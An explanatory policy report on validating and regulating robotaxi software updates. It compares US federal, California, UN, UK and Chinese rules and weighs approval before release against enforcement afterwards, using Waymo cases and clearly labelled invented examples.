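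The repeated entries into closed lanes suggest that Waymo validated its fixes on too narrow a set of cases, though only its internal test records could confirm this. Engineers who develop a fix from known failures will check that it prevents them. This is necessary, but it can't show whether the fix works for failures with a slightly different cause. To find out, they can hold back some of the failures, and they should hold back whole closures instead of individual cars. For example, they could develop a fix from the Phoenix entries alone, test it on the closure in the Bay Area, and then swap the two. A fix that works only on the closures it was built from isn't ready.

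The same check would work for the crowd update after engineers have retrained it with more slow walkers. If the new examples show children and people with walking sticks, engineers could test the car before release on cases they left out of the retraining, such as people in wheelchairs, a man who stops to tie his shoelace and a woman who turns back for a dropped glove. If the car waits for people with sticks but sets off while someone in a wheelchair is still crossing, it has learned to recognise sticks and still doesn't check that the crosswalk is clear.

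## What regulators require when the software changes

Under US federal law, a robotaxi company can change how its cars drive around crowds and send the update to every car without first telling a regulator. China's rules call for a ministry to approve the same kind of change. Other jurisdictions mostly fall between the two, and ask whether an update affects something they have already approved, such as the area where the cars drive. Retraining can change how a car responds to pedestrians without affecting anything they have approved.

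### Federal law in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA writes safety standards, investigates defects and oversees recalls, but it doesn't approve vehicles before sale. Its standards mainly assume a human driver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025), and none covers how a car should drive past pedestrians.

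A manufacturer needs an exemption to leave out equipment that federal standards require. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) reports that in 2026 NHTSA granted the first such exemption for commercial robotaxis without the usual controls. A company may therefore need federal permission to remove a brake pedal but not to retrain the network that controls braking.

After release, companies must report certain crashes under NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order. Under the June 2025 amendment, operators of automated driving systems have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Crashes that cause only property damage above $1,000 go into a monthly report. Near misses don't have to be reported, so the extra close encounters on the invented scorecard wouldn't appear in the federal data. NHTSA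 would probably learn of the problem only after a car had hit someone or a pedestrian had complained.

Fischer notes that the Department of Transportation treats a traffic violation by an automated car as possible evidence of a safety defect, so repeated failures to yield at a crosswalk could lead to a federal investigation even if nobody is hurt.

Once a company decides that a fault is a safety defect, it has five working days to notify NHTSA. It doesn't need the agency's approval for the repair, and it can file before it has a repair, as Waymo did when its cars could drive into freeway construction zones. In its reply, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA reminds Waymo to send eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones. Over the roughly five years those reports cover, a company that releases software every four weeks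 would replace it about 65 times. Any of those releases could undo the repair, so the company has to keep testing for the recalled fault long after the last car has received the fix.

### Federal proposals in late 2026

No federal law or rule yet requires a robotaxi company to write a safety case. On 3 September 2026, the US Department of Transportation published a national strategy that promises "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" (*Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*). According to Fischer, the strategy creates no binding duties. NHTSA is also preparing guidance that should cover remote software updates, but companies will be free to ignore it.

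Work on the competency standard has barely begun. The Office of Management and Budget's federal rulemaking agenda scheduled an advance notice for October 2026, in which NHTSA asks for comments before drafting a rule. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, hopes to finish the standard before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. He wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

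The agenda calls for tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", which suits some behaviours better than others. A test of whether the car stays stopped for a school bus could easily meet that description. A federal crosswalk test would probably be as simple as existing track tests, and the crowd update could pass it but still start moving too soon behind slow walkers. NHTSA will also have to decide when the standard applies, because federal standards traditionally apply to a vehicle when it is built and sold, and a robotaxi may receive dozens of new software versions after that.

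Two bills in Congress would require a safety case. One of them, the SELF DRIVE Act, covers cars and would require manufacturers to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. A House panel advanced it on 10 February 2026. The bill would also override state laws on automated vehicles, as Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that companies would not have to submit their safety cases routinely, according to Smart Cities Dive. Regulators would have to know what to ask for, and would probably ask after something had gone wrong.

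PolicyRisk's bill summary, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, describes a safety case for each "version" of an automated driving system. A company would need about 13 safety cases a year if "version" means every release, but a single one could cover years of retraining if it means a hardware generation. The rule that implements the act would have to define the term.

The other bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, is a transport funding bill with a section on automated commercial vehicles that would leave out most robotaxis, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*. By June, the House committee responsible for cars had passed part of its contribution to the funding package without any major provisions on automated vehicles, Holland & Knight (2026) reported. In mid-November, campaigners were still urging Democrats to abandon the transport bill, according to Wilson's *Petitions Push Democrats to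 Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026). Bills that haven't passed lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### What California approves

In California a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it can carry the public in automated cars. The state adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists the changes for which a company has to amend its permit and wait for approval:

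- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a rise of more than 15 mph in top speed
- a new area
- the removal of a condition that the permit excludes or restricts, such as fog
- a new vehicle model
- different days or hours of operation.

New software isn't on the list, so the crowd update would need approval only if it also changed something that is. This would happen if, for example, the company had told the DMV that its cars couldn't operate in dense crowds and now wanted to remove that condition. A company that describes its operating conditions broadly at the start therefore has fewer approvals to seek later. Waymo's permit covers every type of road, every speed limit, all hours, and all weather except widespread snow or ice, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), so Waymo could retrain its cars to drive through crowds within its approved area without seeking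 approval.

One provision might still apply to a large behavioural change. The DMV can immediately suspend a company's permit if its cars have automated functions that the company didn't disclose in its application. The rules don't make clear whether moving slowly through a crowd is a new function or merely better driving.

The rules also require each company to certify that it will make updates available at least once a year or as safety requires, and in time for any change in traffic law. If members of the public own the cars, the manufacturer must keep the driving system switched off until the owners have installed the latest validated update. The permit rules don't cover driver-assistance systems, so Tesla doesn't need a DMV deployment permit to send its customers a new version of FSD (Supervised).

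To amend a permit, a company submits an updated safety case and evidence of at least 25,000 miles of automated test driving in the intended conditions. The DMV can ask outside experts to review the safety case. The mileage requirement is small; Waymo's fleet drives that far in about an hour. By the rule of three, 25,000 miles without an injury crash rule out only injury crash rates above 120 per million miles, about 32 times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. The test miles can expose glaring faults, but nearly all the evidence about injuries has to come from the safety case.

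### What California hears about, and when

The new rules give the DMV more information than NHTSA gets. Companies with a deployment permit send the DMV quarterly mileage and a summary of the times their driverless cars became immobilised, so the DMV might notice if a software version often got stuck in crowds. They also send copies of their federal crash reports, and would have to continue even if NHTSA withdrew its order requiring those reports. Companies send recall reports to the DMV on the day they file them with NHTSA.

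Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees an automated car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance, even if nobody was hurt. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. After an incident, the DMV can ask for video, a list of similar incidents and the software version. But a company doesn't have to announce each new version, so unless the DMV asks, it can't easily tell whether a rise in notices began with a particular release.

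Counts of hard braking would reveal a regression sooner than crash reports would. Companies have to report braking events from test driving when they first apply to carry the public, but the deployment rules don't require the same reports for cars in service.

### How California restricts a permit

The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, area, road types or hours, or require a human in each car. It can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways. The company has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime.

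The DMV can also suspend cars at once if their driving system is under an unresolved federal recall. Waymo's recall over closed lanes appears to give the DMV grounds to suspend the company's entire California fleet, but the DMV has only kept the cars off freeways. Under this rule, a company is less exposed to suspension if it repairs every car before filing a recall than if it files early and admits it has no fix, even though the early warning is more useful to the public.

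To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data describing how it has dealt with the deficiencies. If the DMV is satisfied, it has to lift the restriction. The rules set no mileage, test or deadline. In Waymo's case, Potter reports, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on the road, and has given no timetable. "Other hazards" could mean almost anything. Both sides would benefit from agreeing in advance on how many closures the cars must handle correctly, including some that the engineers didn't use to develop the fix.

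### The Public Utilities Commission

A robotaxi company in California also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. The DMV's new rules leave the Commission's requirements unchanged, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Each company has a passenger safety plan and must submit a new one for approval if it intends to make operational changes that materially affect the plan.

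The DMV approved a larger area and a new vehicle for Waymo on 21 November 2025, and Waymo asked the Commission to approve the matching plan on 28 January 2026. The public had 20 days to protest. The previous time, the Commission gave its approval 45 days after the DMV did.

The plan covers things such as how riders contact staff and what happens if a trip is interrupted. The crowd update mostly affects people outside the car, so it probably wouldn't require a new plan. It might if cars began getting stuck in crowds and Waymo had to change how it helped passengers.

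### Europe and the United Nations regulations

European countries approve a vehicle type before manufacturers can sell it, and much of the technical detail comes from United Nations regulations under a 1958 treaty. Countries that apply a regulation recognise each other's approvals. The United States isn't a party to that treaty.

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates. A manufacturer has to show an approval authority that it has a sound process for managing updates, and the resulting certificate lasts up to three years. For every update, the manufacturer records which vehicles are affected and checks whether the change touches anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If it doesn't, the manufacturer can release the update without asking the authority. Otherwise, the authority decides whether to extend the approval or require new tests. The European Union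 has required compliance for all new vehicles since July 2024.

Checking whether an update affects approved behaviour is easy for a new radio menu but hard for a retrained network, since any retraining might affect that behaviour. A cautious manufacturer would consult the authority about every release, while a less cautious one could decide that better pedestrian predictions do not affect the approved functions.

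UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, requires driver-assistance systems to monitor whether the driver is paying attention. It also requires manufacturers to report on how these systems operate after release, including any safety-critical events. A major update to such a system could therefore need approval in Europe, although the manufacturer could send it to American customers overnight.

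The newest text, UN Regulation No. 185, covers automated driving systems in vehicles from small four-wheelers to lorries and buses (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The UN's vehicle forum voted for it on 24 June 2026. The UN notified the treaty's members on 30 July, and they have six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. Until then, the European Union has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which date from 2022 and originally allowed 1,500 vehicles per type each year.

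Regulation No. 185 requires a safety case and a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks. The manufacturer must show that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Session reports published by GlobalAutoRegs describe an approach that relies more on these documents and on reporting from the road than on pass-or-fail tests. Draft guidance covers which kinds of occurrence companies must report and how they should show that a simulator is credible.

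This approach has an advantage over a fixed test when software changes often, because an authority that has audited how a company retrains, tests and monitors its software can focus on whether the company followed that process for the crowd update. But an audited process can still miss a fault, as Waymo's did with school buses, so reports from the road matter more than the certificate. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules but regards them as a starting point rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

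The forum also adopted a parallel text for countries that don't use type approval. It contains similar requirements for a safety case, testing and monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). NHTSA helped shape it, but American companies won't have to follow it unless the agency turns it into domestic rules.

### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. Under the Act, ministers authorise vehicles that can drive themselves, and a company takes legal responsibility for how each one drives. The safety principles for authorisation must aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers". The Act also lets ministers change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and makes it a crime to withhold or falsify important safety information.

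Most of the practical rules depend on secondary legislation. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small pilot services without a safety driver from spring 2026, and aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. The Act doesn't specify which software updates need fresh approval, so that will depend on the detailed rules and the conditions of each authorisation. Gardner (2026), in *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, expects the UN rules to help make deployment in Britain possible. If Britain adopts the UN approach, a company would update its safety case for the crowd update and report on the results.

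China has gone furthest towards requiring approval before release. In 2021 its industry ministry barred manufacturers from adding or updating automated driving functions remotely without approval. A filing system introduced in 2022 sorts updates into three groups. A manufacturer can release an update that leaves technical performance unchanged after filing it. If the update changes safety, energy use, emissions or theft protection, the manufacturer must also submit evidence that the vehicle still complies. If it affects an automated driving system, the ministry must approve it.

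In February 2025 the ministry and the market regulator also tightened supervision of updates to driver-assistance systems. A manufacturer that fixes a safety defect with an update has to file a recall, as in the United States. These rules were written for carmakers, and robotaxi fleets on pilot permits also have to meet the conditions set by the city where they drive. A company that retrained every four weeks would have to ask for approval 13 times a year or combine its changes into fewer, larger releases.

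### The rules compared

In the last column of the table, we assume that the crowd update changes how a driverless taxi behaves, but not its hardware or where and when it drives.

| Jurisdiction | Release without approval | Report | Approval first | Crowd update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Any driving software that keeps the vehicle within federal standards | Specified crashes and safety defects | Exemptions from vehicle standards | No approval |
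| California | Software within the permitted conditions | Crashes, mileage, immobilised cars, police notices and recalls | New areas, road types, vehicles or hours, and other listed changes | Probably no approval |
| Countries applying UN rules | Updates that don't affect the vehicle's approval | Safety-relevant events, under Regulation No. 185 once in force | Updates that affect the approval | Depends on how the company and authority classify it |
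| United Kingdom | Still to be settled in detailed rules | Still to be settled in detailed rules | Authorisation of the vehicle | Depends on the conditions of authorisation |
| China | Minor updates, after filing | Updates and recalls | Updates to automated driving functions | Ministry approval |

### Approval before release or enforcement afterwards

The best argument for requiring approval before release is that pedestrians shouldn't be put at risk to find faults in the software. An outside reviewer also lacks the company's commercial interest in deciding that the software is ready.

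The main drawback is delay, which affects repairs as well as new features. California's DMV has 30 business days to decide whether an application is complete, then another 30 to ask for corrections, or about 12 weeks in total. If Waymo's school bus hotfix had waited that long and citations had continued at 1.7 a week, there would have been about 20 more citations. A regulator could exempt urgent repairs, but companies would then have a reason to describe ordinary changes as urgent.

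Reviewing each release before it reaches the cars can stop faulty software, but it also delays safety improvements. As an invented example, suppose a fleet gets 13 software releases a year, each making the cars 1% safer, and has 2.6 injury crashes a week, as Waymo's does. A 12-week review would keep the cars three releases behind, causing about four extra injury crashes a year. If 2% of releases contain a serious regression and reviewers catch a quarter of those, they would stop one about every 15 years. Each catch would have to prevent about 62 injury crashes to make up for the delay. With a one-week review, it would have to prevent about five.

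The calculation counts all injuries equally, and regulators may reasonably accept some delay to prevent a regression that endangers children. But the example shows that a slow review has to be very good at finding faults to justify the delay. A reviewer who only read a summary of Waymo's August 2025 release would probably have approved it. To find the school bus fault, the reviewer would have needed to run the software on scenes with stopped buses.

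Enforcement after release works best if the regulator hears of problems early and can act quickly. California restricted Waymo's freeway driving within a week of the November incidents, while NHTSA was still examining the school bus fix a year after the company released it. Recalls are also a weaker deterrent than they used to be, because a robotaxi company can repair its cars remotely and avoid the heavy cost a carmaker bears when it has to replace a part in a million cars.

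Some regulators approve a plan for making changes instead of reviewing each change separately. In the United States, the maker of a medical device that uses machine learning can get advance approval for a plan that lists the kinds of change it expects to make and the tests each must pass. It can then release changes within the plan without a new application. A robotaxi regulator could do the same for retraining. The company could release the crowd update if the new version met agreed limits for driving around slow walkers, school buses and children, but it would need separate approval to drive into crowds that its cars had previously avoided.

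Even without requiring approval, a regulator could ask for a short notice with every release that gave the version number, the intended changes in behaviour and the results on a fixed set of scenes. This would take the company little extra work, since it needs those results to decide whether to release the software. The regulator should also keep some scenes secret and change them regularly, or engineers will fit the software to the test. Running the secret scenes would be hard, because the regulator would have to rely on the company's simulator or build one that works with every company's sensors.
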